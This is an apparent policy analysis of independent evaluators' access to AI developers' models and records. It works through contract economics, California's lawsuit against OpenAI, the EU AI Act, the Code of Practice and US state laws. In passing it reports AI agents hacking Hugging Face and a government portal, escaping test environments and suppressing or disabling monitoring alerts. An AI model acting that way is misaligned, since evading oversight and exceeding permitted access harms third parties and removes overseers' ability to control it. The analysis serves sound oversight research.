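In November the unpublished evidence was less favourable to Anthropic than the published version, while in March it was mixed. These cases involve only one evaluator and one developer, so they can't establish a general pattern. But they give readers a reason to suspect that redactions may remove details that would have changed their minds.

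### The bargaining of October 2026

Anthropic now lets METR publish without its approval, but two people familiar with negotiations over embedded evaluators told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. In September, Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Anthropic announced its terms with METR a week later.

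The companies mainly worried that evaluators who worked inside one developer could take trade secrets to another. The parties discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. An observer might well prevent leaks, but would also make it harder for staff to speak candidly. Any ban on working inside two developers must apply to individuals rather than whole organisations, because METR has since signed an agreement with OpenAI as well.

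A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies said a more basic difficulty is that the information a developer most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to explain a risk. The November study is a clear example of this overlap, which no contract wording can fully remove.

Anthropic told Reuters that it was inaccurate to describe all of its discussions as seeking significant control over publications. It said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked and built a relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information,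 and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Neither reply really contradicts the anonymous accounts. Anthropic objected to a description of "all" its discussions and confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied having a veto over the full text but kept the right to redact it, and a company that can redact anything it considers confidential may not need a veto. Language in one contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask their contractors to agree to such terms, but a contractor who fixes a payroll system has no duty to inform the public, whereas an outside evaluator is of little use without that duty.

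The September promises left plenty of room for this bargaining, because a company that doesn't count redaction as editing can remove most of the evidence and still say it has no editorial control. In a public letter that month, which more than 200 researchers have signed, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. Without that protection, an evaluator may hesitate to use any right it has to publish.

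## Why developers keep or break their promises under pressure

An evaluator will eventually ask for something that even a carefully drafted access agreement doesn't cover, perhaps in the week before a launch or while the developer is fighting a lawsuit. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem in ordinary business. Their work helps explain why OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more than it had promised, and why evaluators should not rely on the same generosity next time.

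### What a contract cannot list

The economist Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize for work on contracts, much of it about how they are incomplete. The parties can't foresee every situation, and it may not be worth describing all the ones they can. They also can't prove everything in court. An evaluator and a developer may both know that an engineer was unhelpful in an interview, but a judge would struggle to establish it. Hart therefore asked who decides what the contract leaves open. It is usually the owner of the asset, who has what economists call residual control.

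A developer owns its logs, so it keeps control over any log that the agreement doesn't mention. If OpenAI and METR had agreed on a detailed list of records in April 2026, it could not have included the agents' message boards, which only came into use in May. A promise of "all relevant records" would have covered the boards in principle, but someone at OpenAI would still have decided what was relevant. Anthropic's terms with METR list only the exceptions, so they leave less to the developer's discretion than OpenAI's lists of what evaluators will receive.

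### What a relationship can enforce

Companies routinely do business under incomplete contracts. In 1963 the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay published a study based on interviews with businesspeople and lawyers in Wisconsin, many of them from manufacturing companies. The companies often left important terms vague, and when something went wrong they usually settled it informally without consulting the contract. A company that sued a customer was likely to lose that customer, so companies were more willing to go to court when the relationship was ending anyway.

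In 2002 the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy published a formal model of such relational contracts. These are informal understandings that each side keeps because breaking them would cost more in future business than it would gain today. They can cover things that no court could check. A simplified version of the condition, with a chance of detection added, fits access agreements:

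T ≤ p × [δ/(1 − δ)] × V

Here T is what the developer gains by withholding something now, and p is the probability that the evaluator finds out. V is the value of the relationship to the developer in each period, which might include credibility with governments and early warning of problems its own staff missed. The developer gives the next period a weight of δ relative to this one, where δ is between 0 and 1.

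If the evaluator discovers the withholding and leaves, the developer loses V in every later period. Discounted to the present, those losses total δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, or [δ/(1 − δ)] × V. The developer does no better by withholding as long as T is no larger than this total multiplied by the chance of detection.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and V is 2, so the loss is 9 × 2 = 18. The developer then keeps its promise at any T up to 18 if detection is certain, but only up to 5.4 if the chance of detection is 30%.

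| Gain from withholding (T) | Detection certain (limit 18) | 30% chance of detection (limit 5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise |
| 10 | Keeps its promise | Withholds |
| 30 | Withholds | Withholds |

Macaulay's manufacturers had less reason to worry about detection, since a buyer notices when a shipment doesn't arrive, but an evaluator may never notice a missing record. When T is 10, raising the chance of detection from 30% to 60% lifts the limit to 10.8, which is enough to make withholding unprofitable. Completeness checks like METR's are one way to improve detection. When T is 30, better detection can't make withholding unprofitable. Either the gain has to shrink or something else, such as a legal penalty, has to increase the loss.

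The formula also assumes that an evaluator who catches the developer withholding will leave, but the evaluator may stay because it needs the access. If it leaves only half the time, the limit falls from 5.4 to 2.7, and the developer withholds even when T is 5.

People within a company also have different interests. The manager in charge of a launch gets most of the benefit from withholding access, while the value of the relationship with evaluators goes to the company as a whole, and perhaps mainly to the staff who deal with governments. A company can therefore sincerely want to keep a promise even when one of its managers has a strong incentive to break it.

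### Launches, share offerings and rivals

The Hugging Face investigation was an unusually easy case for cooperation. OpenAI had announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), so it could no longer hide the break-in, only the details. Officials and journalists were watching, which made a public quarrel with METR riskier for OpenAI. Before a launch, the public usually doesn't know about the problem, a delay costs money, and few people know that an evaluator is waiting for data. OpenAI's helpfulness in August is therefore fairly weak evidence of how it would behave in the week before a major release.

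A launch raises T only briefly. An engineer who can't spare a day just before the release could probably have spared one a month earlier, so early delivery dates would remove some of the temptation, but not all of it, because the final version of a model doesn't exist until close to the launch. The developer could also agree to postpone the launch by three days if the evaluator gets the final model three days late. The manager who controls the schedule would then have a personal reason to deliver the model on time.

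Share offerings can raise T much further. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*), and Reuters describes AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations. At a $1 trillion valuation, a finding that lowered a company's value by 1% would cost its shareholders $10 billion. Good relations with a nonprofit evaluator are hardly worth that much, so this resembles the case where T is 30.

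But a company that sells shares must also tell investors about serious risks, and buyers can sue if it hides one. Its lawyers may therefore want evaluators to find problems before the sale, while the company can still disclose them. Reuters cites the share offerings as one reason companies guard their trade secrets so closely, but does not report that any company withheld evidence from an evaluator because of an offering.

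Rivalry can both discourage and encourage access. It makes leaks more damaging, and the most valuable secrets are often about what makes a model more capable, which an evaluator may need to know. But a company also looks bad if its competitor lets outsiders in and it does not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both pledged to embed evaluators on 12 September, and it is very likely that at least one had the other in mind. OpenAI's terms, two months later, were much narrower than its pledge. Competition seems better at producing matching promises than matching access, probably because the public can easily compare promises but can barely compare the access companies give.

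### Does California's suit punish candour or silence?

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

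The suit gives developers some reason to disclose less. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta then told the public that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", although not all 80 were confirmed cyberattacks.

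The Associated Press reports that Bonta also cites two of OpenAI's own publications. In October the company disclosed that agents inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and in November it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers could learn from both publications, but seeing Bonta cite them might lead those developers' lawyers to advise against publishing anything similar.

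OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that California's suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A simpler explanation for why California sued OpenAI first is that its agents attacked another company, so the suit is weak evidence that candour is a serious mistake.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to the complaint quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). Bonta's office says it can't tell how large the problem is because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

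OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes this, pointing to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. When Bonta announced a subpoena at the end of September, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

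The suit followed less than seven weeks later. Large companies often spend longer than that negotiating what a subpoena covers, so a limited response by mid-November could mean obstruction or ordinary legal caution. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on LessWrong, argues that if OpenAI did stonewall, it is hard to believe its public statements about transparency are sincere. That seems right, but the allegation that OpenAI stonewalled is disputed.

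If Bonta's account is accurate, METR received far more than the state did. By 16 August, OpenAI had let METR's team read about 1,300 transcripts, though it had no legal duty to. The state had subpoenas and says it received a few dozen redacted messages. The comparison is rough because METR and the state asked for different things, but we would expect this difference from the theory of relational contracts. METR had accepted a narrow scope and OpenAI's right to redact, and both METR and OpenAI had reason to work together again. The state was building a case in which it could use anything OpenAI handed over.

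Lawsuits could also limit what evaluators see, even if no agreement changes. A company that expects to be sued may put its lawyers in charge of the next internal investigation so that legal privilege protects more of the records. Anthropic's terms with METR already exclude privileged information. An evaluator working under similar terms could then be denied the best account of an incident.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on the day California sued it, although it had known about the state's investigation for weeks. It has also used outside scrutiny in its defence, with Pusateri citing the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" as part of the company's response to the incident. Yet the four agreements do not cover whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the question closest to California's claims. A cautious lawyer would have advised leaving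 that question out, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for doing so.

The court case might eventually make withholding riskier. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand the other's evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow cautions that this depends on the case not settling before trial. If records that a company hid from an evaluator can surface in court two years later, p is higher than it looked. According to Vinyas, the requests in other states' suits against OpenAI include a halt to developing new models until third parties have verified its safeguards. A company facing such an order would have much more to lose by falling out with a trusted evaluator.

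For now, the suit probably makes it riskier for a company to volunteer details, and also riskier to refuse them to someone with a subpoena. Evaluators don't have subpoenas, so the first effect matters more to them. State attorneys general could help by treating a company's openness with evaluators as a reason for leniency, because the company would then risk less by being candid.

### The evaluator's own temptation

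Evaluators face a similar choice when they find something embarrassing to a developer. An evaluator that softens the finding may keep its access, and it loses its reputation only if someone finds out. That is probably unlikely, because drafts and negotiations are usually confidential. With the same invented numbers and a 10% chance of exposure, softening benefits the evaluator on balance whenever the access at stake is worth more than 1.8. By this calculation, evaluators' honesty is less protected than developers' promises. But the formula leaves out conscience, and many people who choose this work care a great deal about getting the answer right.

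Rumman Chowdhury, who was US science envoy for AI under President Biden and now runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters in October that without agreed standards, developers could control the access evaluators depend on, which gives them leverage over what gets reported. In Chowdhury's view, evaluators understand that developers expect something in return for access, even when nobody says so.

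Chowdhury described a general pressure but gave no example of an evaluator softening a report. METR has come closest to providing direct evidence, by admitting that its need for good working relationships affected some of its editorial choices. But METR has still published a lot that developers would have preferred to keep quiet, so the pressure may affect emphasis more than conclusions.

Outside funding helps with part of the problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that nonprofits in Anthropic's planned pilots would use their own money. Anthropic pays Accenture, however, and the two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, so a harsh report could endanger much more than the evaluation fee. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other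 significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and Accenture plainly does not meet that standard.

Donors can fund an evaluator in a developer's place, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. METR was not paid for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic still had the chance to review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

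Evaluators should find it riskier to soften their findings when a developer uses several of them, since one may publish what another played down. This works only if they examine some of the same evidence. OpenAI gave its four evaluators different assignments, so they will have few chances to contradict one another. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers. A company with many evaluators to choose from can invite back only the most lenient.

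The developer has less leverage over tests of public models. Once a model is on sale, a researcher with no agreement can test it and may show that an earlier report was too lenient. This puts some pressure on evaluators who had early access to be accurate. Such testing can't reveal lenient judgements about internal logs or an unreleased model, and the researcher still needs an account that the company can close.

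### A safe harbour for uninvited researchers

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues tried to solve the problem of closed accounts with a post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They pointed out that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited the testing needed to find a model's flaws. Researchers who tried to make a model produce dangerous instructions, so they could report the weakness, could lose their accounts or be sued. Companies enforced these rules unevenly and often offered no formal way to appeal. The risk of suspension alone could deter someone who needed the same account for other research.

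Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The main American laws at issue are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking, and the section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on getting around technical locks. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would promise not to close or restrict researchers' accounts for this research.

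To keep criminals from gaining legal protection by claiming to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues would limit it to people who could later show that they had followed the rules. Decisions about blocking accounts are harder, because a company has to make them before it knows what the user will do. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could help review applications in advance, or at least hear appeals after a suspension. This seems workable for a few hundred academics, but less so for every user who asks about a dangerous subject such as explosives.

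Some companies already protected security researchers, but mostly for traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so researchers whose findings embarrassed them had little assurance of protection. OpenAI extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed stress testing but made no explicit legal promise.

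Progress since then has been limited. Researchers had also petitioned for an exemption from the copyright law, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024 on the grounds that the real obstacle was companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account. In 2025 Longpre and many of the same colleagues renewed the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* and added standard reports for flaws and a way to share them with every affected developer. Many evaluators evidently still don't feel safe, since their public letter in September 2026 again asked for protection from retaliation.

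### Testing agreements with the US government

Unlike some other partners, a government agency doesn't need a developer's goodwill to survive, and the developer may want the government's goodwill. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 soon led to pre-release tests. Working with its British counterpart, the institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and OpenAI's o1 in December.

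Testing continued after the change of administration in January 2025, even though the institute got a new name and a mission with more emphasis on national security. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the renamed center had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Help like this makes the relationship valuable to a developer, and it causes little embarrassment if the developer can announce the problem and the fix together.

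Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put more strain on this kind of cooperation. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in 2026, after Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The designation doesn't cancel an agreement with the testing center, which belongs to the Commerce Department. But a company in Anthropic's position might reasonably doubt that cooperating with one department will help its standing with another, and might worry that test results could reach officials who want to use them against it. Both concerns make cooperation less attractive. On the other hand, a company in conflict with one department has more reason to stay on good terms with the others.

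The quarrel did not end Anthropic's dealings with the administration. CBS News reports that Amodei was among the executives who signed the White House accord in September. However, signing a voluntary statement of principles takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of cooperation. It would be more informative to compare how early the center received each new Claude model, and with which safeguards removed, before and after the dispute. Good relations do not guarantee access either, as Britain's institute found with Claude Mythos 5.1.

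## What changes when the law requires cooperation

The American testing center and its British counterpart could not require developers to give them access to a model. A law can change that, but some AI safety laws give evaluators no more access than a pledge does. How much an evaluator can rely on a law or pledge depends on who may demand access, what they can demand, how soon the developer must provide it, and what happens if the developer refuses.

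### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves all four matters open. Its signatories include Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether it works, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports.

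The accord's wording on outside evaluators is narrow. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it as calling for assessments of whether controls "are operating as intended". An evaluator could find that a monitoring system works as intended even if its design is too weak to catch a capable model. The evaluator's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers mentions publishing it.

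NDTV Profit reports that Trump likened the "morally binding" accord to a constitution, while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles. A moral obligation has some force if the public can see who is keeping it. But the four layers include no date for appointing an auditor, so a company without one in December can say it is still looking. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. That could fill the largest gap in the accord, but the companies would then be writing the rules for their own audits.

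The accord may matter most if Congress takes up the subject. By signing it, the six executives described these controls and audits as "critical" and accepted that it may make sense to write them into law. Any of them would find it awkward to argue later that mandatory audits are unnecessary.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority the right to demand access. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Amendments this year postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the 2026 date for general-purpose models.

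The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes the Commission's power to ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must include a purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines.

Article 92 covers access to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it received was insufficient or if it needs to investigate risks on a European scale. It can do this itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for source code. Refusing access, or giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page.

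The phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 could have caused the same disputes as "appropriate access" does in private contracts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles many of them in the regulator's favour. Access can include the model's weights, the computers it runs on, and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission sets the deadline and can specify how many requests the connection must handle, so a developer could not grant access but obstruct the evaluation with a low rate limit. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. No private agreement described so far gives an evaluator all of this. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing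 Act*.

These powers cover models and documents, and they do not clearly extend to people. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a separate power to inspect premises and interview staff, but that power applies to AI systems, meaning products built on a model. Where OpenAI makes both the model and the product, as with ChatGPT, the AI Office could presumably interview its staff about the product. It is less clear that the office could question a researcher, as METR did in August, about agents that never left the company's own test environment.

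When the Commission appoints an expert, it must assess their independence by considering any contracts they have had with the developer, or with other developers, over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have current agreements with OpenAI. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the developer can object, and the organisations with the most relevant experience will tend to have the most ties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says that there are few qualified independent evaluators and that the AI Office's own unit for the riskiest models is small.

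Appointed experts must also keep sensitive information confidential, so they might see far more than METR saw at Anthropic but be able to tell the public less. This kind of compelled cooperation mainly serves the regulator, and the public benefits only if the regulator acts on or publishes what it learns.

### The Code of Practice

Most evaluators will never work for the Commission, so the code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant to them. Companies can sign the code to show how they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

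Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories evaluate their riskiest models themselves and also have qualified outsiders do so. The outsiders should get adequate access, which can include the model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, past test results, enough computing power and engineering help. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

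METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which shows how much "appropriate" leaves open to interpretation even when it comes with a figure of 20 days. This does not prove a breach, because that figure is an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

A company can skip outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to find one. This could happen often because few qualified evaluators exist. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company makes that judgement, partly from quick benchmark tests, so a mistake in its own testing could also exempt it from the outside evaluation that might have caught the mistake.

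The code's rules for models already on sale come closest to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Signatories promise to give selected independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. A company's disclosure procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is necessary, such as when publishing the findings would make the risk materially worse. Because these promises appear in the part of the code on monitoring after release, an evaluator who tests a model before release can't safely assume that they apply.

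Perhaps the most useful clause requires a signatory to send the AI Office a report, before it puts a model on the market, describing the access and resources its outside evaluators had. The company can instead have the evaluators send this information themselves. An evaluator that got the model late could then tell the regulator, even if its contract kept it from telling the public.

But the code is voluntary. European Union lawmakers noted in this year's amendments that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Christoph adds that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. Signing therefore gives companies some advantage, but an evaluator can't sue to get its 20 days.

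### What the AI Office has asked for and received

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in Europe, found supervision "very cooperative" until then. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request. Article 91 contains no such exception for models, so developers would be unwise to assume from the title that answering is optional.

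Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent them guidance on how to conduct external evaluations, because good evaluations need expertise and enough time.

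By early November the companies had answered, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office had asked how they used outside experts to test their models. Virkkunen described such testing as an obligation under the AI Act. That goes a little further than the Act's text, which requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models but mentions outside testing only as an option alongside internal testing. The firmer duty comes from the code. A company that had not signed the code would probably contest that duty in court if it were fined for using no outside evaluator.

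On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking in how many incidents agents had escaped their test environments, which models were involved, and which incidents happened in Europe. Companies must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said they had, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen thought the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

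Three months after its powers began, the regulator was still asking for a basic count. By then METR had read about 1,300 transcripts of one incident under an agreement that OpenAI could have declined to sign. This comparison makes the voluntary route look somewhat better than it is, since METR studied only that incident in depth and never had a complete list either. But an official can have a legal right to information without knowing which records exist. METR found the gaps in its records by checking one set against another, and the AI Office will need staff who can do the same.

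These were all requests for information. Virkkunen spoke of formal investigations as a possible later step, and the Commission had not announced using Article 92 to gain access to a model, though it is preparing to do so. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Until the Commission uses these environments, nobody knows how a developer will respond to an order for employee-level access.

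### The longer record of the Digital Services Act

The EU has had a similar duty for large online platforms and search engines since 2023. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, on terms that would all be useful to an AI evaluator. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions, and not hamper or unduly influence their work. If auditors can't examine something, their report must explain why.

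The results have been less impressive than the law's terms. In some of the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, since a finding either way could have affected a live case, but it left readers with no audit opinion on the matters that most worried the regulator. An AI auditor reviewing a company during a lawsuit might well do the same. The platforms also choose their auditors, so the law makes them cooperate with the firm they hire but doesn't ensure that the firm asks difficult questions.

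Article 40 of the same law gives independent researchers who meet certain conditions a right to get publicly accessible data from a platform without undue delay. For internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets the project and sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes on grounds such as trade secrets. If it does, it must propose another way to provide the data or offer something equally useful. AI evaluators usually have no such procedure, so a developer can refuse a request that involves a trade secret without offering an alternative.

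X, formerly Twitter, shows how long a company can resist this right. The Commission opened a case in December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024, and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. Besides two other breaches, it found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, and that its application process unnecessarily hindered them. The decision came more than two years after the duty began to apply. In that time an AI developer might release and retire several generations of models, so a ruling on access to one of them could come too late to be useful.

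X was unusually defiant, but in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. Christoph argues that early enforcement changed behaviour, because platforms that had treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission began asking questions. That is plausible, but it is harder to show that the platforms' auditors or researchers received better data.

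### American state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publicly disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law gives evaluators no rights, and a company can comply by disclosing that no outsider was involved.

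SB 53 has a sensible rule on redaction. Developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive information from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Evaluators have had to negotiate for weaker terms than these. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

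New York's RAISE Act also does not give outside evaluators a right of access. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal in Congress and Anthropic's bill is a draft, so evaluators can't rely on either yet. If one becomes law, it will matter whether an evaluator can demand particular records and whether someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. A requirement to "undergo an audit" would let the company decide which records to share and who evaluates it.

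| Instrument | Who may demand access | To what | Time limit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | Not specified | None | None |
| AI Act | The Commission | Documents, information and the model | Set in each request | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice | Nobody, but signatories promise access to evaluators | Model, information and computing power | At least 20 business days to work, for most tests | None of its own |
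| Digital Services Act, audits | The auditor the platform hires | Data, premises and answers | Yearly audit | 6% of turnover |
| Digital Services Act, researchers | Eligible researchers, through a regulator for internal data | Data | "Without undue delay" for public data | 6% of turnover |
| SB 53 (California) | No right for evaluators | Not applicable | Not applicable | $1 million per violation of its other duties |
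| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | No right for evaluators | Not applicable | Not applicable | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### How large a penalty has to be

The earlier model of a developer's promises can include a legal penalty, F. The developer now loses both the relationship and the fine if someone discovers the withholding, so it keeps its promise as long as

T ≤ p × ([δ/(1 − δ)] × V + F)

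In the example, the relationship was worth 18, and a developer that gained 30 by withholding would do so even if detection was certain. A fine of 12 is enough to deter it if detection is certain, but the fine has to be 32 if the chance of detection is 60%, and 82 if the chance is 30%. A regulator that is weak at detecting withholding therefore needs penalties several times larger to get the same result, and even larger ones if it can't prove some of the cases it detects.

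Real fines may be too small to secure cooperation when a company has the most to lose from a damaging finding. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €600 million. In the earlier example of a share offering, a damaging finding cost shareholders $10 billion, so a company weighing only the money would accept the fine.

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it or have it recalled. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers of these powers on 11 September. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Losing European customers for several months could easily cost a developer more than the maximum fine. But removing a model would also hurt the European businesses that use it and have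 political consequences. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation, Soares reports. Developers may reasonably doubt that the Commission would recall a leading American model because some logs arrived late. Governments can also obstruct each other's inspectors directly, as the long dispute between the United States and China over company audits showed.

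### What compulsion might cost

Critics of compulsion worry that a company will do only the legal minimum once the law defines one. The California suit partly supports this, if the state is right that its subpoenas produced public blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. X's conduct also partly supports it, because X had a clear duty to researchers and still kept terms that barred them from collecting data. But neither company was giving investigators generous help that the law then reduced. A better test would compare the same company's behaviour towards the same evaluator before and after a duty took effect, but no such comparison exists yet for AI developers.

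There is firmer evidence that lawyers will replace engineers in answering questions. Article 91 expressly allows lawyers to answer for their clients. Mondaq advises companies to review and verify every answer before sending it and to train the staff who might have to respond. This is good legal advice, but it rules out most of what made the Hugging Face inquiry work. OpenAI helped METR check its estimated times by looking up when 20 actions had actually happened. Under a formal request, someone would first have had to decide whether the request covered those times.

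Lawyers can also improve the evidence. An engineer who wants to help may still send whatever is easiest to find. A careful lawyer may check how the engineers searched for the records and insist that they do it properly, because the developer remains fully responsible if its lawyers' answer is incomplete or misleading. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI faced a fine when METR's second set of transcripts turned out to cover only about 30% of the attack.

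There is little evidence so far that companies will volunteer less when the law requires cooperation. In October and November, after the AI Office's powers took effect, OpenAI published unflattering findings about its own agents, and Anthropic gave METR the broadest access any evaluator has described. But four months is a short time, and both companies were under heavy public pressure after the summer's incidents. Without the law, they might have disclosed either more or less. California's suit threatens candour more directly than the AI Act does, because it quotes a company's own publications against that company.

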